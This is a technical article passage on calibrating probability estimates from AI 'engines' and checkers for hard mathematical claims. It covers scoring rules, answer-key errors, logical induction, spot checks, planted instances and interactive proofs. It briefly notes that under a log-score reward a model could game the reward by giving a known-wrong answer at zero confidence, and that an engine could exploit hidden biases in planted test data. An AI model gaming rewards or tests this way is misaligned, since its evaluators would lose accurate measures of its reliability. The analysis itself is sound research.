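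*Talking about truth with ChatGPT* (Freiberger, 2025) reports a talk in which the Apple researcher Sinead Williamson said that large language models tend to be well calibrated overall. A model can be well calibrated overall and still make large errors on the hardest questions, just as engine A was calibrated on the numbers up to one million but wrong about the small ones. Williamson and her colleagues also tested 20 models and found that none could reliably summarise in words the range of answers it might give to a question. The summaries often listed arbitrary possibilities. An engine that returns a probability for each digit of a number would give such a range directly, so a checker should use those probabilities and not the engine's description of them.

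### Rewarding calibration

Lin, Hilton and Evans thought that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be a more principled way to train confidence than the one they used. A simple version gives the model 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and then subtracts the Brier score of its stated confidence q. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

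p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The model earns the most on average by stating a confidence q equal to p, its chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², so it also has a reason to choose the answer most likely to be right. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right, it earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and only 0.20 by stating 100%. If it were rewarded only for right answers, it would earn 0.6 on average in both cases and have no reason to prefer either confidence.

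If the log score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, even if the model stated 30%. The model could earn 0 instead by giving an answer it can tell is wrong and stating 0% confidence. An engine could not do this, because the checker chooses the claims and the engine supplies only the probability.

A trainer can compute either reward only on easy claims. Kadavath and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that calibration learned on these will carry over to harder ones, since their model was also calibrated on its training task.

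### Hard problems that somebody has solved

Every test problem in these experiments has a known answer, since it could not be graded otherwise, so someone has either solved it or built it with a known answer. The hardest tenth of MMLU-Pro is hard for language models, but it still consists of exam-style questions with an answer among the options. Claims that nobody can settle may differ from these problems in ways that no such test would reveal. Kordi and colleagues found that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty grows, and the gap between exam questions and such claims could be larger than any they measured.

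Known answers also leak into training. Pretraining data includes textbooks, solutions and discussions, so a model "trained only on easy questions" may have already seen thousands of hard ones with their solutions. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that their models had seen the test questions. This makes the hopeful results of 2024 harder to apply to an engine. If easy examples work by drawing out knowledge from pretraining, they may help much less with a claim whose answer nobody has written down. This is less of a problem for the addition experiments, because a random 60-digit sum has almost certainly never been written down.

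If a checker can settle claims that take up to a day of computing, for example, researchers could still train an engine only on those that take less than a minute and test it on the rest. An engine that failed would be a poor candidate for harder claims. Passing would be some evidence, though not proof, that the engine could also handle claims that take longer than a day.

### Wrong answers in the key

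The recorded answers to hard problems are also more likely to be wrong. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected version of part of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. This was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, though some of the errors may have been in the problem statements rather than the answers. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that people who have a PhD, or are studying for one, make mistakes on as many as 40% of some specialised physics problems. They also found that training on easy questions can work better than training on hard ones when the hard ones have more errors in their answers.

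A faulty key makes a calibrated model look overconfident. Take questions whose answers are numbers, and let e be the share of the key that is wrong. A right answer counts as right only if the key is also right, and a wrong answer will hardly ever match a wrong key by chance. If the model's answers are right with frequency p, the measured frequency is

p × (1 − e)

For true-or-false claims, a wrong answer does match a wrong key, so the measured frequency is

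p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

The table shows what a checker would measure for a perfectly calibrated model if 10% of the key were wrong and the errors had nothing to do with the model's own:

| Stated probability and true frequency | Measured, numerical answers | Measured, true-or-false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 89.2% |

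When the model is 90% confident, it seems to be overconfident by 9 points on numerical answers and by 8 points on true-or-false claims. If 42% of the numerical answers in an answer key were wrong, answers given with 90% confidence would appear right only 52% of the time.

If errors in the answer key become more common with difficulty, a well-calibrated model can appear to grow overconfident as problems get harder. Suppose 2% of the key is wrong for the easiest numerical problems and 20% for the hardest. A model that is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence will then appear to be right 88% of the time on the easiest problems and 72% on the hardest. Training on the faulty key would make the model underconfident on the hardest problems, because a proper scoring rule would reward it for stating 72% when it is right 90% of the time.

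Errors in a benchmark's answer key also distort difficulty ratings based on model performance. If the recorded answer to a question is wrong, nearly every model fails it, so item response theory will rate it as very hard. If 2% of the answers to GSM8K's 1,319 questions were wrong, about 26 questions would be affected. If those all landed in the hardest of ten equal groups, they would make up about a fifth of that group, and training on easy questions would not improve a model's score on them.

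Errors in the key can also make the model look better than it is, if the people who wrote the key made the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a stated confidence of 90% and gets 80 right. If the key contains the model's wrong answer to 10 of the other 20, its measured accuracy is 90% and it looks calibrated. Reviewing only the questions where the model and the key disagree would not reveal these errors, because the two agree on those 10.

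## What can be guaranteed if hard claims are eventually decided?

The experiments described so far train a model once and then test it. A checker could instead run indefinitely, eventually deciding every claim, while the engine gives its probabilities long before the answers arrive. In 2015 and 2016, researchers associated with MIRI studied what an engine can achieve under these conditions. They proved that it can become calibrated on claims far beyond what it has time to compute, though they could not say how long this would take.

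### Answers that arrive later and later

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) begins with a training scheme that a checker could use. The checker shows a learner the results of many small computations and trains it to predict the results of medium-sized ones. It then shows the learner the medium-sized results and asks it to predict the results of large computations. If the checker later runs the large computations too, the learner eventually gets feedback on every prediction, but the wait for it keeps growing.

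Theorists usually judge a forecaster that makes an endless sequence of predictions by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best rival on some list. They want the regret per prediction to shrink to zero. When the delays before claims are decided keep growing, this is impossible in general, and even the best possible forecaster can fail to achieve it.

The proof uses fair coins. The forecaster makes 1 prediction about the first coin, 10 about the second, 100 about the third and so on, and sees each coin only after making all its predictions about it. (The correlated clusters of claims about pi have the same structure.) The best forecaster always says 50%, for a Brier loss of 0.25 per prediction. A gambler always gives heads 100%. Suppose that the first four coins are tails, tails, tails and heads:

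| Coins so far | Predictions so far | Best forecaster's total loss | Gambler's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 2.75 | 11 |
| 3 | 111 | 27.75 | 111 |
| 4 | 1,111 | 277.75 | 111 |

The gambler was wrong about three coins out of four, yet it now leads by 15% of the largest possible loss. A second gambler, who always bets on tails, takes the lead in the same way when a coin lands tails. A forecaster would have to favor the correct outcome on every coin to avoid high regret against both. A learner that follows whichever gambler has the best total will keep switching between them.

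Giving later predictions less weight helps in this example, because each coin can then count about equally. But the gamblers win again if the number of predictions per coin grows faster, say as 10^(10^k) for coin k. Someone could choose a new discount for each case, but Garrabrant and colleagues think this amounts to building in the right forecaster from the start.

Their own algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a chain of predictions, each made after the answer to the previous one is known. In the coin example, a chain contains one prediction per coin, so a gambler gets credit for a lucky guess only once. EvOp compares pairs of forecasters from a numbered list on chains where they disagree by more than some margin. It then copies the forecaster whose worst comparison is least bad, with a handicap for those further down the list.

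Suppose one forecaster on the list makes the best possible predictions on some subsequence, and all of those predictions eventually get answers. Then the difference between EvOp's loss and that forecaster's loss on the subsequence is guaranteed to shrink to zero. There is no such guarantee if the list contains only good but imperfect forecasters, as any list of trained engines probably would.

Chains are also slow. After ten coins, there is still a 5.5% probability that the gambler who bets on heads has a lower loss on the chain than the best forecaster, and ten coins take 1,111,111,111 predictions. If the answer to a prediction made on day n arrives on day 2^n, a chain that starts on day 1 continues on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the next day's number has 19,729 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues give a general bound that grows this way, and say that calling it weak would be an understatement.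 The bound is infinite if some computations never finish.

Methods that learn from every answer can do better when few answers are missing. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) describes how a single learner can adjust its learning rate to delays with no upper limit, since it knows how late each answer is. But the calculation must treat each missing answer as if it would have required the largest possible correction. In the coin example, about nine tenths of the answers are missing just before each coin appears.

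### Fixed facts that look random

The coins in this example are truly random, so the best forecast is clear. Mathematical claims have fixed truth values, so we need to define what it means for them to look random. Garrabrant and colleagues attempted this in 2015 with a test named after Benford's law, which gives the frequencies of first digits in many collections of numbers.

The Benford test uses the sequence 3↑3, 3↑↑3, 3↑↑↑3 and so on, with one more arrow each time. A program passes if it runs within a set time limit and the probability it assigns to the nth number beginning with a 1 approaches log₁₀ 2, about 30.1%, as n grows. A programmer who knows this answer can easily pass by writing a program that always returns it.

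The generalised test is harder to cheat. The program must converge to the right probability p on every sequence of claims that looks like tosses of a weighted coin. To see whether a sequence looks like this, take any program that selects some of its claims within the time limit. Let r be the share of true claims among the first m it selects, and let k be the program's length in bits. The sequence qualifies if, for every such program and every m from 3 upwards,

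|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m

where c is a constant for the whole sequence. Real coin tosses stay within a limit of this kind with probability 1. Longer programs get more leeway because there are more of them, and some will select mostly true claims by luck.

The 2015 paper also has an algorithm that passes the generalised test. It tests each candidate probability for a claim against objections and replies, which are both programs. An objection picks out a class that contains the claim but has a different frequency of truth from the candidate. For example, if the candidate for "10^100 + 267 is prime" is 0.43%, an objection could pick out nearby numbers ending in 7, of which 1.09% are prime. A reply narrows the class to a part where the candidate fits better. The algorithm measures frequencies on claims it has had time to decide. An objection counts for more if it rests on many decided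 claims and is a short program, and a reply counts for less if it is a long one. The algorithm returns the candidate that holds up best against its strongest objection.

This algorithm is far too slow to use. The bound on its running time for the Nth claim includes a factor of N⁴, on top of the time it allows each program it simulates. For the millionth claim, that factor is 10^24.

The original Benford sequence also shows how little feedback an endless sequence may provide in practice. Its first two numbers, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, begin with 2 and 7. The third is 3↑↑↑3, whose first digit nobody expects to find. Anyone who learned from this sequence alone would therefore have only two answers, neither of them a 1.

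### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction deals with fixed facts and late answers together. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a market:

- A slow process proves theorems. On day n it has a finite list of them, and the list only grows. For example, it could contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- Each day the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every claim. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 80 cents represents a probability of 80%.
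- Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. On day n a trader has time polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ steps, to choose a rule for its orders.

A trader can test whether n is prime in that time, since trial division takes fewer than √n divisions. It can therefore make money from a market that prices the claim "n is prime" at 1/ln n on day n.

A trader's winnings are hard to measure while some claims remain unproved. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling the claims true or false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far, judged only by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling gives the trader's shares a value. A trader exploits the market if these values have a fixed lower bound but no upper bound over time. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and prices that satisfy it form a logical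 inductor.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. If a trader buys one share a day, its possible loss grows until the claim is proved. After that, it gains 50 cents a day without risk, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from claims that no proof ever settles. If it buys ten shares in one claim at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, it pays $5. A proof that at least one of the two claims is true makes the shares worth at least $10, even if nobody finds out which claim is true.

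### Why such prices exist

The construction has two parts, a trading firm and a market maker. The firm combines all the traders, which a computer can list by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit. It runs each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, scaling down the trader's orders whenever they could exceed the budget. It gives the kth trader with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). The traders' weighted losses can total at most $2, so if any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.

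The market maker sees the firm's rule for placing orders before it sets the day's prices. It looks for prices at which the firm wouldn't trade, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, where trading can't make a profit. Suppose the firm has only two traders, and p is the price of a claim in dollars. The first orders 0.9 − p shares and has a weight of 1/2, while the second orders 0.3 − p shares and has a weight of 1/4. The market maker sets the price at 70 cents, because the first trader then buys 0.2 shares, the second sells 0.4, and the weighted orders cancel.

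Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if traders' orders change continuously as prices change, so the criterion allows only traders of this kind. Without this restriction, a trader could switch abruptly from buying the claim "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents" when it is priced below 50 cents to selling it at 50 cents or more, and no price would stop the trader from trading.

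The market maker finds approximately suitable prices by trying lists of fractions until one limits the firm's gain on day n to at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever claims turn out to be true. These gains add up to less than $1 over all time, so neither the firm nor any trader in the firm can exploit the market.

### Belief ahead of proof

Several theorems about probabilities follow from the criterion. They concern a sequence of claims φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write down in polynomial time, even if deciding them takes far longer. Every claim must have a proof or a disproof, however long. Pₙ(φₙ) is the price of the nth claim on day n.

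The simplest theorem is provability induction. If every claim in the sequence is provable, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1

and if every claim is disprovable, the price tends to 0.

For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Claim n is that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n, and running the program on that input proves the claim. If the run takes 2^n days, proving claim 30 takes more than a billion days. Yet for all large enough n, the market prices claim n close to $1 by day n. If it kept pricing such claims at 90 cents or less, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the program to finish and collect $1, gaining at least 10 cents each time and never risking more than $1.

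The price of the general claim, that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, settles strictly between $0 and $1 because the claim has neither a proof nor a disproof.

Where a sequence mixes true and false claims without any usable pattern, the market learns the frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true claims tends to p in every infinite selection that somebody could make efficiently from the claims and the market's prices. For such a sequence,

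Pₙ(φₙ) → p

The example uses digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. If there is no efficient way to predict these digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents. Provability induction is the special case p = 1, since every claim selected from a list of theorems is true. A stronger version of the theorem uses the idea of waiting for answers, from the work on delays, and implies a price of 50 cents for the correlated clusters of claims about pi.

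### Calibration and bias

Recurring calibration also applies to sequences that are not pseudorandom. Suppose the market prices infinitely many claims between a and b, such as 79 and 81 cents. If the share of true claims among them converges, it converges to a value between a and b. If it doesn't converge, it still returns infinitely often to that range or arbitrarily close to it.

In symbols, let tᵢ be 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false, and let sᵢ be 1 if its price is well inside the limits and 0 if it is outside. The share is

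(s₁t₁ + … + sₙtₙ) / (s₁ + … + sₙ)

Near the limits, sᵢ rises gradually from 0 to 1 because traders' responses to prices must be continuous. If the rise spans half a cent, a claim at 80 cents counts fully and one at 79.2 cents counts as 0.4 of a claim.

Recurring unbiasedness prevents the market from improving its calibration indefinitely by giving 80% to claims it knows are true. Choose any weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can compute from the claims and the prices, as long as their total is infinite. The market's bias after n claims is

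[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The bias comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to zero. Someone who can identify the claims that make the market's record look better than it is can give weight only to those claims. The bias on them would then stay at −20 points, which the theorem rules out. The weights play the same role as the groups in multicalibration.

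But a bias that returns to zero infinitely often can be large most of the time. A stronger theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, shows that the bias tends to zero even if the frequency of true claims never settles. It requires the weighted claims to be far enough apart that the answer to each arrives before the next is predicted.

A deferral function f gives the days of the predictions that count. It must satisfy f(n) > n, and computing f(n) must take time polynomial in f(n). A computer must also be able to decide claim f(n) in a number of steps at most proportional to f(n + 1). Suppose that deciding claim i takes i² steps, and count one step as one day:

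| Claim, and day of its prediction | Day of its answer | Next prediction that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 26 |
| 26 | 676 | 677 |
| 677 | 458,329 | 458,330 |

Here f(1) = 2, f(2) = 5, f(3) = 26 and so on. The market's average error on these claims tends to zero, but the average includes only five of the first 458,330 claims. If deciding claim i took 2^i steps, the predictions would fall on days 2, 5, 33 and 8,589,934,593. The theorem also applies to each of the chains that cover other claims, but they are all just as sparse.

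### No date for good prices

These theorems describe the limit and give no day by which the prices are good. Anyone can replace a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days with arbitrary numbers, and it will still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price on day 23 to zero, and the same could be done for the first billion days. Proving that an engine satisfies the criterion would therefore provide no information about its probabilities during any fixed period of use.

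A particular algorithm might still have a known schedule. But no program can calculate, for every provable claim, a day after which a given logical inductor's price stays above 99 cents, and likewise for every other threshold below $1. If it could, people could use it to determine whether any claim has a proof:

1. Search for a proof of the claim.
2. At the same time, calculate the deadline for each threshold, on the assumption that the claim is provable, and watch the price after that deadline.
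3. If the price is ever at or below a threshold after its deadline, the claim has no proof.

One of the two searches must succeed, because the price of an unprovable claim settles below $1. But logicians have proved that no program can determine provability for every claim in a theory rich enough to describe computer programs. Chen and colleagues use a similar argument for their result on how far to check.

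The algorithm is also impractical, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. To test one list of prices for 100 claims, the market maker may have to consider all of the roughly 1.3 × 10^30 ways of labelling them true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical induction will prove useful in the way Solomonoff's theory of prediction has. That theory describes an ideal predictor that no computer can run, but its basic method of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in practical machine learning.

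### Claims that never pay out

A faster algorithm would still need answers. In the earlier example, the engine assigns 90% instead of 30.1% to the claim that a power of 3 starts with 1, when no computer can find the first digit. A trader who knows the right probability can sell shares in such claims at 90 cents, with an expected profit of about 60 cents each. But the trader loses 10 cents on each claim that turns out to be true. After ten sales it has $1 at risk, and if that is its limit, it has to stop until some answers arrive.

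In the theory, the answers eventually arrive, because every one of these digits has a definite value that a long enough computation would reveal. The trader then collects about $6 on average and starts again, until the market corrects its prices. If the answers don't arrive while anyone is using the engine, the trader makes ten sales and the price stays at 90 cents. The only other pressure on the price comes from theorems that connect claims, like the proof that at least one of two claims is true. A theorem that at most 400 of some 1,000 claims are true would make the 90-cent price costly even if nobody ever decided any of them.

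A trained engine is in this position with its hard claims. Its checker can get some feedback by asking for predictions before long computations finish. Suppose the first round of claims takes a minute to decide, and each later round takes ten times as long as the one before. The checker starts all the computations at once and asks for each round's predictions as soon as the previous answers arrive. The seventh round's answers arrive after 1.9 years, and the eighth round's after 19 years.

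Each round could contain thousands of claims, but an engine that goes wrong at a certain scale may go wrong on all of them together. So after almost two years, the checker would have only six increases in difficulty as evidence of how the engine extrapolates. If the engine goes out of use before the eighth round ends, its predictions for that round never get feedback, and the theorems on calibration and bias don't limit how wrong they can be.

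## Can the checker obtain hard problems together with their answers?

An engine may have one second to give a probability, while its checker has a month to find the answer. The checker may also know how somebody constructed the problem, or have a proof that took years to find. So a claim can be far too hard for the engine to work out and still be easy for the checker. Such claims make good tests because the engine has to estimate the answer, as it would for a hard claim, and the checker can score the estimate.

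### Spot checks

Suppose an engine has given probabilities for a million claims, each of which would take a computer one day to settle. Settling them all would take one computer about 2,700 years, but the checker can choose some at random and settle only those.

Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 a bound that tells the checker how many to choose. Give each claim a score between 0 and 1, such as its Brier score, and draw n claims at random. The probability that their average score differs by t or more from the average over the whole batch is at most

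2e^(−2nt²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points (t = 0.05), setting the bound to 5% gives n = ln 40 / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, so 738 claims are enough for 95% confidence. They would take one computer about two years, or 738 computers one day. The formula does not include the size of the batch, so 738 claims would also be enough for a batch of a billion.

| Margin | Claims needed for 95% confidence | Claims needed for 99% confidence |
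|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 | 265 |
| 5 points | 738 | 1,060 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 26,492 |

To measure calibration, the checker has to group claims by the probability the engine gave them (about 70%, about 80%, and so on) and sample from each group separately. With ten groups, 1,199 claims from each are enough for 95% confidence that the measured share of true claims in every group is within 5 percentage points of the actual share.

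A spot check puts the engine in the most favourable of Taylor's situations, because the checker could have computed any of the claims. The checker must pick which claims to check at random, after the engine has committed to its probabilities, and from the claims people will use the engine for. The bound holds even if many of the claims are true or false together, since it relies only on the random choice. But it applies only to this batch. If the whole batch depends on one digit of pi, the sample will accurately measure the engine's performance on the batch, but that performance will reflect its luck with that digit.

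A sample can also miss rare errors. If the engine is disastrously wrong about one claim in 1,000, a sample of 738 has a 48% chance of including none of those claims.

The guarantee covers only claims whose answers can be computed. If the checker can't settle a tenth of the sampled claims, it can't simply drop them, because they may be the ones the engine handles worst. An average Brier score of 0.10 on the other nine tenths leaves the overall average anywhere between 0.09 and 0.19. If the checker can't settle any of the claims, the average could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

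### Planted instances

A checker can avoid the long computation by starting from the answer. For example, it can pick two random 300-digit primes and multiply them. This is quick, but nobody knows how to recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The checker then asks the engine for the probability that the smaller prime ends in 3. The best answer anyone knows how to give is 25%, because large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often. Since the checker already knows both primes, it can quickly score the engine on thousands of these products.

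A problem built from its answer is called a planted instance. The general method uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The checker picks x at random, gives the engine f(x), and keeps x as the answer. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) uses the pairs (f(x), x) as an example of data that is easy to generate even though no efficient program can calculate the probabilities behind it.

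Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and assumptions about hardness can turn out to be wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Such a disproof would not in itself make factoring easy. If an engine learned to factor quickly, the checker's answers would still be correct, but the test would no longer show how the engine handles claims it can't work out.

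A bigger worry is that planted problems may differ from the ones people care about. For instance, the claim that a 600-digit number is the product of exactly two primes is true of every number in the example above, but of only about half a percent of all numbers that size. An engine trained on the planted numbers would learn to assign this claim a probability of 100%.

For factoring, the checker can generate random numbers whose prime factors it already knows. Eric Bach found a way to do this in the 1980s, and Adam Kalai later found a simpler one. To get a random number up to 1,000, Kalai's method starts at 1,000 and keeps picking a random whole number between 1 and the previous pick until it reaches 1. If the picks are 420, 83, 12, 3 and 1, the primes among them are 83 and 3, and their product is 249. The method keeps 249 with probability 249/1,000 and otherwise starts again. It also starts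 again whenever the product exceeds 1,000. Every number up to 1,000 is then equally likely to come out.

Other planted problems contain traces of how they were made. To plant a formula for a SAT solver, the checker can pick a hidden solution by setting each variable to true or false, generate random clauses such as "x or not y or z", and keep those that the solution satisfies. There are eight ways to place the "nots" in a clause of three variables, and the solution satisfies seven of them. In four of those seven, a given variable appears in the form that the solution makes true. Each variable therefore appears in that form 57% of the time instead of 50%, and if it occurs in 100 clauses, its more common form matches its hidden value about nine times in ten. Makers can remove a bias they know about, but an engine might exploit one they have missed, and it would then be well calibrated on planted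 formulas without having learned anything useful about others.

These formulas are also all satisfiable, so they can't test whether an engine recognises one that has no solution. Many claims, such as those about the 10^100th digit of pi, can't be planted at all, because the checker can't choose the answer.

### The best probability an efficient program can give

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, asks what probabilities a reasoner with limited computing power should assign. In the opening example, a friend sees the licence plate 7614829 and offers ten to one that the number is composite. Few people could test this in their heads, but it is easy to see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number, which raises the probability that it is prime from about 6% to about 22%. Taking the bet is reasonable at those odds, even though the number is composite (271 × 28099).

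Kosoy's estimation problem consists of a function f, which gives the right answer to each question (1 for true and 0 for false), and a probability distribution over the questions of each size k. An estimator P is a program that runs in time polynomial in k. It is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k)

where ε(k) shrinks towards zero as k grows. The left side is P's average Brier score. It may be poor, but no efficient program can beat it by more than a vanishing amount.

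A nearly equivalent condition is that no efficient test can find a pattern in P's errors. A test S looks at the question and at P's probability and returns a number, say between −1 and 1. For every efficient S,

average of (P(x) − f(x)) × S(x) ≈ 0

Engine B fails this near one million because it ignores last digits. Let S be 1 for numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and 0 for the rest. B's probabilities are about 10.8 points too low where S is 1, so the average is 0.4 × (−0.108), or about −0.043. Raising those probabilities by that amount would improve B's overall Brier score by about 0.005. In general, if the average is c, subtracting c × S(x) from P(x) improves the Brier score by at least c². An optimal estimator's score can improve by at most ε(k), so c can be no larger than √ε(k).

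The errors of an ordinary conditional probability likewise have no pattern that the available information could reveal. Kosoy replaces limited information with limited computation and recovers many of the usual rules of probability. If two events can't both happen, adding their estimates gives an optimal estimate for the event that one of them happens. Dividing the estimate for "L and M" by the estimate for M gives an optimal estimate for L on the questions where M is true, provided that M is not too rare.

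Optimal estimators are also calibrated. If P assigns a probability between a and b to a share α of the questions, the fraction of those that are true is within √(ε/α) of that range. When ε is 0.0001, the margin is 5 percentage points for a group containing 4% of the questions. For a group containing 0.01% of them, the margin is 100 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Kosoy identifies the exact optimal probability for one kind of planted problem. The checker picks two random strings of k bits, x and y, and gives the engine y and f(x), where f is a one-way function that never sends two different strings to the same output. The claim is that x and y both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. If x = 1011 and y = 1101, they share a 1 in the first and last positions, so the claim is false. The checker has x and can compute this immediately, but no efficient program can do noticeably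 better than a coin toss without x, so 50% is optimal.

### When do solved examples lead to an optimal estimator?

Kosoy proves that every estimation problem has an optimal estimator if programs may use advice, a string that depends only on the size of the question and that the program is given rather than having to compute. The advice can name the best short program for that size, but finding it may take a huge amount of computation or be impossible.

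A more useful theorem applies when an efficient program can generate questions from roughly the right distribution together with estimates of their answers. The estimates can be noisy as long as they are right on average. If the generator works without advice, so does the optimal estimator, which proceeds as follows:

1. Generate l⁴ solved examples, where l is the length in bits of the longest program it will consider.
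2. Run every program of up to l bits on all the examples, with a time limit.
3. Take the program with the smallest total squared error and run it on the actual question.

This makes planted instances a way to find good probabilities as well as test them, but the method isn't practical. For l = 20 it needs 160,000 examples and about 340 billion runs, and a 20-bit program can do very little. The number of programs doubles with each extra bit, so l can grow only as fast as the logarithm of the problem's size. The estimator is therefore optimal only compared with very short programs.

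Fortnow gives a reason why no efficient learner can do much better in general. Someone with a cipher's secret key can generate any number of encrypted messages along with the originals. A program that contains the key can decrypt new messages, but a learner that could find such a program from the examples would have broken the cipher. So an engine may miss the best rule no matter how many solved problems it trains on.

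If an engine can't find the rule, it should treat the data as random, and Fortnow proves a version of this too. A pseudorandom generator might expand a 128-bit seed into 1,000 bits, so that only 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible strings can occur. Even so, any efficient model that fits the output at least as well as the uniform distribution must be close to uniform. A model that fitted better by favouring certain strings could be used to tell the output from random bits, which can't be done efficiently if the generator is secure.

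Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. This can happen when there is only one question of each size, as in the Benford test with its sequence of enormous powers of 3. "Always true" and "always false" are both efficient programs, and at each size one of them is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do nearly as well as both at every size, so it has to get nearly every answer right. If no efficient program can do that, no estimator is optimal, including one that always gives 30.1%. Kosoy also sets aside claims like "there are no odd perfect numbers", because nobody knows in advance how long a bet on one would take to settle.

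An optimal estimator stays optimal under some changes of distribution. Suppose an efficient program gives each question a weight W(x) between 0 and 1, and the new probabilities are proportional to W(x) times the old ones. The allowance ε(k) is then divided by the average of W. If W keeps only a kind of claim that makes up 1% of the original questions, an excess error of at most 0.0001 becomes at most 0.01. Reweighting cannot add claims that never occurred in the original distribution, so there is no guarantee about those.

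### Problems whose answers check one another

Some mathematical quantities obey identities that let a checker test a program without knowing the answers. The permanent of a square table of numbers is one. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. A table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has permanent ad + bc. For n rows, the best known exact methods take roughly 2^n steps.

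Around 1990 Richard Lipton showed how to use a program that computes the permanent correctly for most tables to find the permanent of any table. Given an n-by-n table A, his method picks a random table R and runs the program on A + R, A + 2R and so on up to A + (n + 1)R, with all arithmetic done on remainders after division by a prime larger than n + 1. Each of these tables is completely random on its own, so the program is probably right about it. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so these n + 1 values determine it, and its value at t = 0 is the permanent of A.

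For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let R have rows (2, 5) and (1, 3), and let the prime be 7. The permanents of A + tR modulo 7 are 0, 5 and 4 for t = 1, 2 and 3. A polynomial q of degree 2 satisfies q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3), so the permanent of A is 3 × 0 − 3 × 5 + 4 = −11, which is 3 modulo 7. Direct calculation gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which is also 3 modulo 7.

The checker can also work upwards from small tables. The permanent of an n-by-n table is a sum of n terms, each an entry from the first row times the permanent of a table one size smaller. A checker who trusts the program on small tables can use its answers to test random tables of the next size, correct the rare mistakes with Lipton's method, and repeat the process for larger tables. Easy claims support hard ones here because a proved identity connects each size to the next.

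Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed a general theory of testing and correcting programs in this way. Suppose a program P is meant to multiply its input by 37 and return the remainder after division by 101. The checker picks random x and y and tests whether P(x) + P(y) and P(x + y) differ by a multiple of 101. This test requires no multiplication. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that a program that rarely fails it agrees, on most inputs, with multiplication by some fixed number. The checker then only has to confirm that the number is 37.

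If P gives the wrong answer for x = 5, the checker can correct it by picking a random r, such as 60, and computing P(65) − P(60). This is 82 − 99 = −17, or 84 after adding 101, which matches the remainder when 5 × 37 = 185 is divided by 101. If P is wrong on 1% of inputs, this correction fails at most 2% of the time, whatever x is.

These methods need exact answers that are nearly always right, which an engine may not have. Lipton's method requires 21 correct values for a table with 20 rows. If the engine's most probable value were right 90% of the time, independently for each table, all 21 would be right 11% of the time. An engine that gives every remainder the same probability has no best guess to correct. Most claims also lack the kind of identity these methods need. Joan Feigenbaum and Fortnow showed in the 1990s that the satisfiability problem has no reduction to random cases of the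 kind Lipton used, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

### Answers that come with a proof

A checker can also get answers from someone with much more computing power, without having to trust them. In an interactive proof, the checker asks this prover random questions that a false claim is very unlikely to survive. Suppose the prover claims that g(x, y) = x + 2xy adds up to 4 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1:

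1. The prover adds up the two cases of y for a general x and sends the result, 4x. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, where 4x is 20. The prover sends g(5, y) = 5 + 10y, and the checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 20.
3. The checker picks a random y, say 3, and calculates g(5, 3) directly. It is 35, which matches 5 + 10 × 3.

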